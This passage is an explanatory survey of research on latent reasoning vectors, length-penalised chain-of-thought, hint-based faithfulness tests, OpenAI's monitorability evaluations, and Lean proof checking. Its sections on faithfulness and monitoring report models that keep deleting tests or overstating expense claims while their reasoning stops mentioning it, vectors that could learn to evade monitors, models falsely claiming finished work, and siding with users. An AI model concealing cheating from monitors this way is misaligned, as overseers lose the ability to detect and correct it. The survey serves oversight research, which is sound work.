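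Anyone can still run the original, longer computation and compare the jumps with it. The jumps followed it well up to about four or five updates and then diverged from it. To correct this, Shankar added a repair step that cleans up the state after a jump and runs one ordinary update. On the ARC-1 puzzles, the original model scored 40.4%, while the new model scored 39.7% with jumps of two, 34.2% with jumps of four and 28.6% with jumps of eight. This comparison resembles Soar's test of a learned rule against the reasoning it replaced, except that the match is approximate and the steps are vectors, which people can't read.

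### Reading a latent thought

The simplest way to decode a latent thought is to convert the vector into token probabilities, the step the model skipped, and look at the most likely tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the example of calculating how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take if each crossword takes 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. When they decoded a Coconut model's thoughts, the most likely tokens included 30, 40 and 70, the two products and their sum.

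They then searched for complete solutions on GSM8K. For each thought, they took the ten most likely tokens and checked whether the numbers of a known correct solution appeared in a workable order. Depending on the model, they found a solution for 65% to 93% of the problems it had answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those it had answered incorrectly. The search rarely matched solutions to unrelated problems, doing so only 2% to 8% of the time. It could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the share for correctly answered problems fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because their thoughts mostly contained results rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

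This search needs a known solution. When there is none, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess which calculation produced each decoded number and test the guess by changing the question. If a thought decodes to 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, then changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should change the decoded number to 40. Their best results were for Coconut with GPT-2 Small. They verified a full chain for 93% of its correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. However, this model solved only a third of GSM8K problems. When Coconut used Llama 3.2 1B instead, the share of correct answers with a verified chain was up to 49 percentage points lower.

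These results show that the thoughts contain the expected numbers, but not that the model uses them, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. Changing the question changes everything the model computes from it, including numbers that play no part in the answer. Another reason for caution is that Aswal and colleagues decoded correct intermediate results more often from a model with pause tokens than from CODI, even though the model with pause tokens was much less accurate.

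A more powerful decoder makes the problem worse. *Upfront Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to produce vectors from which a decoder can reconstruct a larger model's written solution. The larger model then reads the vectors and writes a shorter chain. With Qwen2.5-7B, this halved the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 5.6%. But the decoder, like a powerful probe, may be solving the math problem itself. If so, it would write 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40 whether or not the larger model computed those products.

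Researchers can test the decoder as they would a probe, by changing the stored number and checking whether the answer changes to match. If they alter the thought that decodes to 40 so that it decodes to 50, a model that adds the decoded numbers should answer 80 instead of 70. If it still answers 70, the decoded steps are plausible, but the model did that reasoning elsewhere or not at all.

### Changing a thought and watching the answer

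No experiment has yet applied that test to a whole decoded chain, but several have removed, swapped or edited latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues removed them from models based on GPT-2 Small:

| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8K | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
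| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut and CODI clearly depend on their vector thoughts for arithmetic. The last model did better without vector thoughts, probably because the final part of its training also included written steps and it went back to writing them out.

A model's answers can depend on its latent thoughts even if it could do about as well without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, write their steps or use latent thoughts. On GSM8K, the Coconut versions were about as accurate answering directly as using latent thoughts, with a difference of no more than one point. They were much more accurate when they wrote their steps.

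Removing a thought also can't show whether its content matters. *CALR* (2026) demonstrates this with Render-of-Thought, a latent reasoning system. Removing the system's vectors or replacing them with random ones reduced accuracy from 43% to 1%. Replacing them with vectors from a different problem gave 42%, and using one constant vector throughout gave 43%. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but it got all the information specific to the problem from the question.

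Coconut and CODI did better on a similar test. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one arithmetic problem and inserted the thoughts it had produced for a second. This pushed the output towards the second problem's answer, so the thoughts carry information about the problem they came from. On ProsQA, the same swap had no effect.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion, that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a simple linear map could turn latent thoughts into close matches for the hidden states of written steps. Small edits to an early thought, chosen to favour the correct answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers.

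Their other figures support a weaker conclusion. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with a full set from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain in the same way changed 95%. The edits show that developers can steer a model through its latent thoughts, but this would be possible even if the thoughts did not record any steps.

### The dispute over unreadable reasoning

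Safety researchers often call reasoning in vectors "neuralese", and many of them want developers to avoid it. A model that plans to cheat on a test may say so in its chain of thought, where a person or a monitoring program can notice. Aswal and colleagues warn that reasoning in vectors removes the main thing overseers can inspect. They also warn that decoding the vectors may give overseers false confidence, because a pattern can look like an explanation without affecting what the model does.

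Written text also makes long calculations easier to check. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more successive steps than the layers can handle has to pass some of its results through the tokens the model writes. Much of the computation stays hidden, but part of any calculation that long has to appear in the text. Latent thoughts remove this requirement because the model can pass the results forward as vectors.

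Others reply that written reasoning was never a full record. Models can leave out their real reasons or write steps that don't affect the answer, so overseers need tools for reading hidden states even when models reason in words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that current latent models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

Some also see an advantage in training. Picking a token interrupts the gradient, which is used to work out how to adjust each number in the model. Developers therefore usually train written reasoning by rewarding whole attempts. If no program can check the result, as with a joke, they need a second model to judge it, and the first can learn to get high scores for bad results. With Coconut, the gradient passes through every thought, so developers can show the model good answers and adjust all the reasoning that led to its own answer, without a second model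 to judge it.

Critics argue that training the vectors with gradients only makes the model's answers resemble good ones on the training examples, and doesn't show why the model gives them. Rewards can train written reasoning towards the same goal, but this takes more computation. If developers also used gradients to make the vectors look harmless to a monitoring tool, the model might learn to evade the tool.

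Existing experiments can't settle this. Most of the decoding results come from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, on school arithmetic and artificial logic. Models trained with Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect this is why the models' reasoning vectors decode into familiar numbers. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might produce vectors that are less readable.

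To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could train two large models on the same data, one to reason in text and one in vectors, and give both a hidden bad habit, such as using leaked answers. One team would monitor the text and another the vectors, with the same false-alarm rate allowed for each. If the second team caught the habit as often as the first, and editing the vectors it flagged stopped the behaviour, the loss of text would matter much less. The critics of neuralese would be right if the second team caught the habit less often and the gap widened as the models grew.

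Testing the claim about training would take a different experiment, in which researchers train one latent model with gradients from good answers and another with a judge's rewards, then test both in situations unlike their training. If the first model behaved better, that would support the claim. If both behaved equally well, the only remaining benefit would be the saving in computation.

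## Rewarding shorter reasoning, and what the remaining text reveals

Developers can also use reinforcement learning with a length penalty to shorten a model's reasoning without replacing the words with latent thoughts. People and monitoring programs can still read the result, but researchers disagree about whether the shorter text is a better or worse guide to how the model reached its answer.

### Scoring four answers

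Asking a model to be brief may not work. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, told a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to solve MATH-500 problems in fewer than 256 tokens. It wrote 3,435 on average. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it wrote 3,815. They therefore trained the model with this reward:

R = c × (1 − α · σ(z)), where z = (length − μ) / s

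Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean μ and standard deviation s describe the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem, so a hard problem that needs long answers carries no extra penalty. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) gives a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for longer answers. The developer sets how much length matters by choosing α, where 0 ≤ α < 1.

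Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 four times. It gets 408 three times, in 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and the fourth time it guesses 417 in 10 tokens. The table shows their scores with α = 0.4 and, for contrast, with a crude penalty that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.006 points per token whether or not the answer is correct. An answer's advantage here is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

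| Answer | Tokens | Reward, α = 0.4 | Advantage | Reward, crude penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 100 | 0.91 | +0.41 | 0.40 | +0.75 |
| 408 | 200 | 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 408 | 300 | 0.69 | +0.12 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| 417 | 10 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.06 | +0.14 |

With the first reward, the shortest correct answer gains the most. A correct answer of any length scores higher than the wrong guess, because it always keeps more than 1 − α of its reward. The crude penalty reinforces the wrong guess and discourages two of the three correct answers. Under that penalty, a model that needed 300 tokens to solve a problem would score better by guessing.

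Arora and Zanette prove that, under ideal conditions, the model with the highest expected reward answers every problem correctly and uses no more tokens than the shortest correct answer. The proof assumes that every problem has a correct answer the model could give and that training can produce any set of probabilities, neither of which is guaranteed in real training.

GRPO is commonly set to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can also undermine the first reward. If the model gets a problem right every time, the rewards differ only because of length. Those differences and the standard deviation are both proportional to α, so the division cancels it. In the example without the wrong guess, the 100-token answer would get an advantage of +1.22 whether α was 0.4 or 0.004. When Arora and Zanette tried this setting, the answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy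 fell sharply. They left the division out of their main experiments.

### How much shorter, and at what cost

The main experiments took only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average token count and accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% |
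| α = 0 | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% |
| α = 0.1 | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 263 tokens, 87.2% | 2,121 tokens, 89.1% | 9,410 tokens, 52.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 133 tokens, 83.6% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

Answers to the easiest problems shortened the most. With α = 0.2, answers became 83% shorter on GSM8K and 27% shorter on AIME. Arora and Zanette attribute this to correct answers varying more in length on easy problems. In an extreme case, the original model wrote more than a page on 1 + 1. It went through apples, toy blocks, binary numbers, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals, and got 2 almost every time. The model trained with α = 0.4 answered in a few sentences.

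The answers also became shorter with α = 0, when the reward ignored length. The training software divided each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which made each token of a short correct answer count for more. This can favor brevity even when the developer doesn't intend it. The shortening disappeared when Arora and Zanette removed the division.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on its own shortest correct answers, a form of rejection fine-tuning. This cut AIME answers to 5,806 tokens, but accuracy fell to 18.3%. Reinforcement learning gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens.

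### Waiting until the model has mastered a problem

A length penalty can do harm if it starts before the model has learned to solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty only to problems the model currently solves on all eight attempts.

For a mastered problem, answers up to the median length keep their full reward of 1. Longer answers lose reward in proportion to the excess:

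penalty = (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

If the median is 1,000 tokens and the longest answer has 2,000, an answer of 1,500 tokens loses half a point and the longest loses a whole point, which leaves it with 0, the same as a wrong answer. The penalty doesn't reward guessing, because it applies only when the group contains no wrong answers. Li and colleagues count the tokens of both the reasoning and the final answer, so the model can't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the final answer.

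The experiment trained MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, on mathematics problems. Only a tenth of each batch consisted of mastered problems to which the penalty could apply. The table shows the results at four points where a developer might stop training.

| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
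| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

Li and colleagues report an overall reduction of 20% to 40% with comparable or better accuracy. But their full recipe ends with another round of training for accuracy alone, which reverses much of the shortening. MiMo's answers were 16% shorter after a brief round of compression but only 3% shorter after the final round, with accuracy about 1 point higher than at the start. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reduction shrank from 21% to 10%, then to 3% after a second cycle. The large reductions and the gains in accuracy on competition problems therefore come from different stages of training.

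A version of MiMo trained to be brief only on mathematics also wrote 32% fewer tokens on programming problems, and its score there rose by 3.7 points. Part of the improvement came from finishing in time, since about 18% of its earlier programs had run past the length limit and now fitted within it. A harsher method, which cut off the answers to mastered problems at a target length, made training unstable. The model's answers became longer on average, and many repeated a meaningless pattern.

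Other methods also adapt the penalty to the problem. *HAPO*, by Huang, Zhang and Cardie, uses the model's earlier attempts at the same problem to push it towards shorter solutions. *ORION* (2025) argues that a fixed token budget leaves too little reasoning for hard problems and too much for easy ones, so it instead gives a bonus to the shorter correct answers.

Adapting the penalty does not determine how long the reasoning should be. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length on mathematics and programming. The accuracy of single answers peaks at an intermediate length, but the accuracy of the model's most common answer keeps rising with length, even where single-answer accuracy has levelled off or started to fall.

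In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer, 408, in 40 of 100 short attempts and a wrong answer, 417, in 45. In 100 long attempts, it gives 408 in 38 and scatters the other 62 over dozens of wrong numbers. A single long attempt is slightly less likely to be right, but the most common answer has changed from 417 to 408. Someone who takes one answer should therefore stop near the length where single-answer accuracy peaks, while someone who samples many and takes a vote may gain from longer reasoning.

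### Planting a hint

These results cover only the model's answers. They don't show whether its reasoning is causally faithful, meaning that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often measure this with a hint test. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." If the model first chose B and now chooses D, the hint probably changed its answer. Researchers then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it justifies D without mentioning the professor, it is unfaithful, even if the argument looks sensible.

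A switch to D shows only that the professor's hint probably changed the answer. Language models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model may switch to D by chance. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example. A model that guesses among four options picks the hinted one 25% of the time. If the model is given the hint, follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint caused 94% of those answers (0.80 / 0.85). A researcher who sees only the two rates, 25% and 85%, can be sure only that the hint caused at least 71% of them (0.60 / 0.85), and can't tell which ones.

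Arora and Zanette's models reasoned less faithfully on the hint test after training with a length penalty. According to Papernotes' summary of their work, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, the faithfulness score fell from 0.622 to about 0.5, which was still higher than the 0.301 scored by a model without reasoning training.

In 2026, two researchers reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small Nvidia model, with the same kind of reward, and also tested the models from the 2025 experiment. They used 5,000 questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with several kinds of hint. In all three model families, a stronger length penalty made the reasoning more faithful, roughly in proportion to how much the penalty had shortened the models' mathematical reasoning.

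### Why the two results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The 2025 test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". In the later test, another language model judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer. Three invented chains show the difference. In each, the model has switched to the hinted answer, D.

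| What the model writes | Keyword search | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor says D, and an expert is likely to be right, so D." | faithful | faithful |
| "The professor says D, but I should work it out myself." An argument for D follows. | faithful | unfaithful |
| An argument for D, with no mention of the professor | unfaithful | unfaithful |

When the two researchers searched for keywords, as in 2025, they reproduced the earlier figures for all but one of the models, within the margin of error. To do so, they also had to try the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt, because its position affected faithfulness a good deal. With the judge, and with the hint in the middle, the same 2025 models became more faithful as the penalty increased, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

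The judge's test is closer to measuring causal faithfulness. A model that claims to disregard the professor and then switches to the professor's answer has misdescribed its reasons, but a keyword search credits it for mentioning the professor. Even a bare mention is useful to someone monitoring for outside influence, because it shows that the model detected the cue. The 2025 result may therefore describe a real loss, though not of causal faithfulness. The judge can also make mistakes.

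The later study also tested whether length alone could explain the increase in faithfulness. Short chains might already have been more faithful, and a penalty might just make the model write more of them. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B's chains of similar length before and after training, and those from the penalised models were still more faithful. They then estimated how faithful the original model would have been if its chains had matched the new lengths. At the strongest penalty, the change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained.

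They found no convincing reason for the rest. They considered backtracking, measured by counting the word "wait". Among chains of equal length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful, but the length penalty reduced backtracking overall. A second test supported the main result. After the model answered, they asked it whether the hint had been a significant factor, and also asked the reverse question to cancel out any tendency to say yes. The penalised models more often reported using the hint, even when the reasoning they were given came from the original model.

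These results come only from small models, and the penalty never cut the output below about 15% of its original length. The trend must reverse at some point, because a model that writes no reasoning cannot mention the hint. The test also counts only questions on which the model switched to the hint, and these may be different questions before and after training. Still, the results are evidence against the view that a length penalty must make reasoning less faithful.

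### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

The same researchers looked for side effects outside the hint test. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with a length penalty, its accuracy was 84%. In half of its failures, the trained model had considered whole paragraphs at once and found no errors. Instructing it to go step by step restored the word-by-word method. Each model made 100 attempts, so the difference in accuracy is suggestive rather than certain.

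In this case, a reader could see the shortcut because the model chose its method at the start of the chain. In a programming task, however, another model that read the chains of thought could not tell when the answer would be cut short. The task was to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most heavily penalised version often stopped after the part it had changed. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part and performance recovered. It was leaving out only text that it would have copied unchanged.

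The penalised models' reasoning could reveal more about a professor's hint while giving no sign that the models were about to omit code. Reasoning can therefore be causally faithful on one kind of question but not on another.

### Text left over from training

Long reasoning can be uninformative too. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including text that contributed nothing to the result. If a model learns to reach the answer in its hidden states, the written steps may remain because an ordinary reward doesn't discourage them. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

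In one experiment, a model decided on loan applications and earned rewards for following a secret rule, such as approving applicants of a certain nationality. After training, it wrote an assessment of each application before deciding. When researchers made it decide without writing the assessment, its decisions were mostly the same, so the assessment had probably had little effect on them.

Some secret rules also make training more likely to preserve misleading text. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants with a negative income. If the model writes about income, it will usually treat a high income as good and make the wrong decision. It will succeed more often when it writes about something else, so training reinforces those attempts. The model can then follow the income rule while writing about credit history. This resembles the false steps that outcome rewards can leave in reasoning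 about mazes, except that here each written statement may be true.

Khullar and Panda find in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* that backtracking can help a model reach the correct answer, but that long chains don't accurately reflect the minimum computation a task needs. A model may write forty steps for a problem that could be solved in fewer.

A length penalty should help by removing some of this leftover text, but it has two risks. On a task that the model can do entirely in its hidden states, such as the loan decisions, the penalty might remove all the text, including remarks that gave an unreliable clue to what the model had learned. The penalty also encourages the model to put more meaning into each word, which could produce private abbreviations that people can't follow. Some argue that long chains are riskier, because a hidden message is easier to spread thinly over many words.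 Nobody has yet shown which risk is larger in practice.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

An overseer may only need to find out whether a model is cheating, rather than get a complete account of how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) therefore measures monitorability, which depends on both the model and the monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

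They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases it flags × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. Random flagging scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which matters when comparing models that cheat at different rates. F1, a standard measure for such classifiers, changes with the cheating rate. If a monitor is right 99% of the time on both cheating and honest work, its F1 is 0.99 when half the cases are cheating but about 0.66 when 1% are. Its OpenAI score is 0.98 in both situations.

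The evaluations cover 24 test environments of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, as the hint test does, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In a more realistic version, the model judges a personal dispute, and the prompt presents the user as one of the people involved.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. Experts list the theorems that each route requires, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning.
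- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that a program or another model can label independently. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have tampered with the tests.

OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning models is fairly easy but imperfect, and that longer reasoning generally makes it easier. Monitorability was generally low when the chains of thought were short. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Monitorability was very low on tasks about personal disputes, which test whether a model's reasoning reveals a tendency to side with the user. Among the outcome-property tests, the monitor missed the most in tasks where the tools failed and the model could claim to have finished anyway. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model probably doesn't need to write about it beforehand.

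These results may not conflict with the finding that shortened models are more open about hints, because the two comparisons differ. OpenAI mostly varied the amount of reasoning by changing the model's effort setting. The study of Qwen3-4B varied the training reward and then compared chains of similar length. A model could be easier to monitor when it reasons at greater length, and training with a length penalty could still make it more open in chains of a given length. Guan and colleagues, however, list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. Training one model with and without a penalty and running both versions in all 24 environments would test that expectation directly.

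In two large reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI also found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little, although two runs are not many. Model size mattered more. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra cost of using the smaller model a monitorability tax. Developers can also recover some information by asking the model about its answer afterwards, for example whether it used the hint. The reasoning the model wrote before replying to this follow-up helped the monitor more than the reply did.

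OpenAI had reason to expect this effect of size, because a larger model does more computation for each token and so can do more of its reasoning in its hidden states. If that is the cause, the text could cover less of the reasoning as models grow, even if developers never penalize length. The evidence is tentative, because OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and one mid-sized model did not fit the trend.

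### Penalising length and penalising content

A length penalty is the same for an admission of cheating as for any other sentence of that length, whereas a penalty on content applies specifically to the admission, which is the text a monitor looks for. The model can avoid the content penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it.

Researchers at OpenAI saw a model stop writing openly about cheating but continue to cheat. They gave it programming problems that it could pass by deleting the tests. When they rewarded only the result, the model described this plan briefly and openly. When they also penalised it for mentioning such plans, it wrote a very long chain of thought that appeared to work on the problem, with only a faint sign at the end that it was about to tamper with the tests.

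A small experiment with expense claims had the same result. The model got more reward for larger claims and lost reward if it wrote about a plan to overstate them. It learned to overstate claims while its reasoning looked innocent, and it kept overstating them when the researcher deleted the reasoning.

A penalty on length can also act as a penalty on content. A sentence such as "I'm relying on the professor here" uses tokens and seldom helps the model reach the correct answer, so a strong length penalty slightly favours dropping it. The study of Qwen3-4B found the opposite on its hint questions, but it applied the penalty only to mathematics problems without hints, where there was no such reliance to disclose. A harder test would be to train with a length penalty on tasks where cheating can raise the model's reward. Guan and colleagues penalised the content of reasoning in some simple experiments,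 and their evaluations detected the resulting loss of monitorability, so the same evaluations could measure the effect of a length penalty on those tasks.

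## Proof assistants and learned step checkers

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can only estimate how the model reached its answer. In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, regardless of how the author found it. Proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean, are programs for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for this kind of checking.

### One command, one long proof

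People usually write Lean proofs using tactics, short commands that build the proof for them, rather than writing out each rule. According to The Lean Language Reference, every tactic produces a proof in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof and does nothing else. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

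The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* includes a small example, (x + 1)(x − 1) = x² − 1, which the single command *grind* can prove. On paper, the proof takes several lines:

1. (x + 1)(x − 1) = x(x − 1) + 1(x − 1)
2. = x·x − x·1 + 1(x − 1)
3. = x² − x + x − 1
4. = x² + (−x + x) − 1
5. = x² − 1

A formal proof splits these lines further, because each use of a rule such as "multiplying by 1 changes nothing" is a separate step. The *ring* command in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, rewrites both sides of an equation in a standard form and uses such steps to build a proof that each side equals its standard form.

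A tactic like *ring* is a macro step with an exact expansion. Lean can print the full proof that the kernel checked, showing where each rule is applied. The printout doesn't show how the tactic searched for the proof, but trusting the result doesn't require that information.

### Proving a procedure once

The explicit proof grows with the size of the polynomials. Proof by reflection avoids this by replacing proof steps with a computation. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes the general method. Someone proves once that a function f returns true only for objects with a certain property. After that, computing f(d) = true is enough to prove that d has the property.

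A simple version for polynomials in x has three parts:

- a way to write expressions as data, such as "multiply (x plus 1) by (x minus 1)"
- a procedure that turns each expression into a list of coefficients, starting with the constant
- a theorem that every expression has the same value as the polynomial with those coefficients, whatever x is

The procedure turns x + 1 into [1, 1] and x − 1 into [−1, 1]. To multiply them, it computes the constant, 1 × (−1) = −1, then the coefficient of x, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and then the coefficient of x², 1 × 1 = 1. The left side therefore becomes [−1, 0, 1]. The right side, x² − 1, gives the same list, so by the theorem the two sides are equal for every x.

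The finished proof contains the theorem and the two expressions, but none of the five lines of algebra. The kernel runs the procedure itself. *MirrorShard* (2013) explains that Coq, another proof assistant, allows this because its logic treats an expression and its computed result as interchangeable, so the computation needs no proof steps. The solver behind Lean's *grind* also uses reflection, according to Lean's *Init.Grind.Ring.CommSolver*, and it handles polynomials with many variables.

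*Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a textbook chapter on Coq, shows how much shorter such proofs can be. An explicit proof that 256 is even starts from 0 and applies the rule "if n is even, so is n + 2" 128 times. The reflective proof is a single call to a checking procedure. The same call on 255 returns no proof, and the attempt fails.

The general theorem proves that the shortcut is a valid step for every possible input before anyone uses it. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every rewrite in their toy grammar, but only after the model had written it. With reflection, someone could in principle unfold the theorem's proof for one equation into a long derivation, but this would not strengthen the guarantee.

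### Larger computations

*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) uses reflection on a much larger problem. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors appears at least twice, as in 72 = 2³ × 3². The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful.

If the first of the three is even, then either it or the third is divisible by 2 but not by 4, so that number isn't powerful. The first number must therefore be odd. The proof divides the range up to 10¹⁴ into thousands of intervals, and the kernel runs a certified search of each interval for two odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. It finds only seven such pairs, and in each case the number between them isn't powerful. For example, the number between 25 and 27 is 26 = 2 × 13.

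Computing inside the kernel is slow. Lean can instead run the procedure as compiled code and accept the result. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct. The work on powerful numbers does not allow this option.

Another approach is to search outside Lean and check only the result. For problems with thousands or millions of true-or-false cases, The Lean Language Reference recommends a tactic that calls a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values satisfying a formula. If no combination works, the solver returns a certificate, and a proven-correct function checks it. The solver can take any shortcut, because a wrong result won't come with a valid certificate. The tactic runs this check as compiled code, so the result also depends on the compiler being correct.

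This makes proof assistants useful for checking AI systems, whose search for a proof may be impossible to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. Mathematicians can check the proof without retracing the search, but they still have to read the theorem to know what was proved. The theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so it doesn't establish the same claim without that force.

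### What the kernel leaves unchecked

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works but states only that its output is in increasing order, forgetting to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the kernel will accept the proof.

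A similar gap affected a real program in 2026. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a post shared by bumbledraven (2026), describes two bugs in software with Lean proofs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Neither bug contradicted what the proofs had established.

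A proof can also rest on an unproved assumption. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof with the word *sorry* or declare a new axiom. One command lists everything a theorem assumes, which should normally be only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) announces a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. Days later, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the "disproof" exploited a different kernel bug. The developers released a fix within about an hour of the bug report.

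For this reason, Lean's documentation puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called *comparator*. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool confirms that the submission proves exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels, so a bug would have to affect all of them to let a false proof through. The tool would still not catch a mistake in the trusted file.

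### Checkers that learn

Most reasoning, such as planning a trip or comparing two contracts, has no formal version. Developers can instead train a second model to judge whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

A learned step checker makes a soundness error when it accepts a wrong step, such as 17 × 4 = 78, and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one, such as 17 × 4 = 68. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately because the model builds on a mistake after a soundness error but can usually try again after a completeness error.

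A checker that must avoid every soundness error can end up rejecting many correct steps. Suppose one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong and the checker has to learn which. If it must never accept the wrong step, it has to reject each unfamiliar step until an expert corrects it, so it may reject 999 correct steps. If it is allowed one soundness error, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one, and that error shows which step is wrong.

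### Generate, check, retry

Balcan and colleagues use the trained checker in a loop:

1. One or more models each propose a next step.
2. The checker judges each proposal.
3. If it accepts any, the system adds the first accepted proposal to the chain and moves on to the next step.
4. If it rejects them all, the models propose again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the rounds run out, the system answers "I don't know". If the chain reaches its full length, the system returns it.

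The loop can discard a step only before accepting it, so any unsound step it accepts stays in the chain.

Suppose a single model has a chance α = 0.2 of proposing a right next step, and the chain has L = 10 steps. Without a checker, it gets the whole chain right with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With N models and an allowed failure rate δ, the maximum number of rounds per step is

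(1/α) × ln(NL/δ), rounded up

For one model and δ = 0.05, this is 27 proposals per step. The chance that all 27 are wrong is 0.8²⁷, or about 0.24%, so a perfect checker would let the system finish about 98% of the time.

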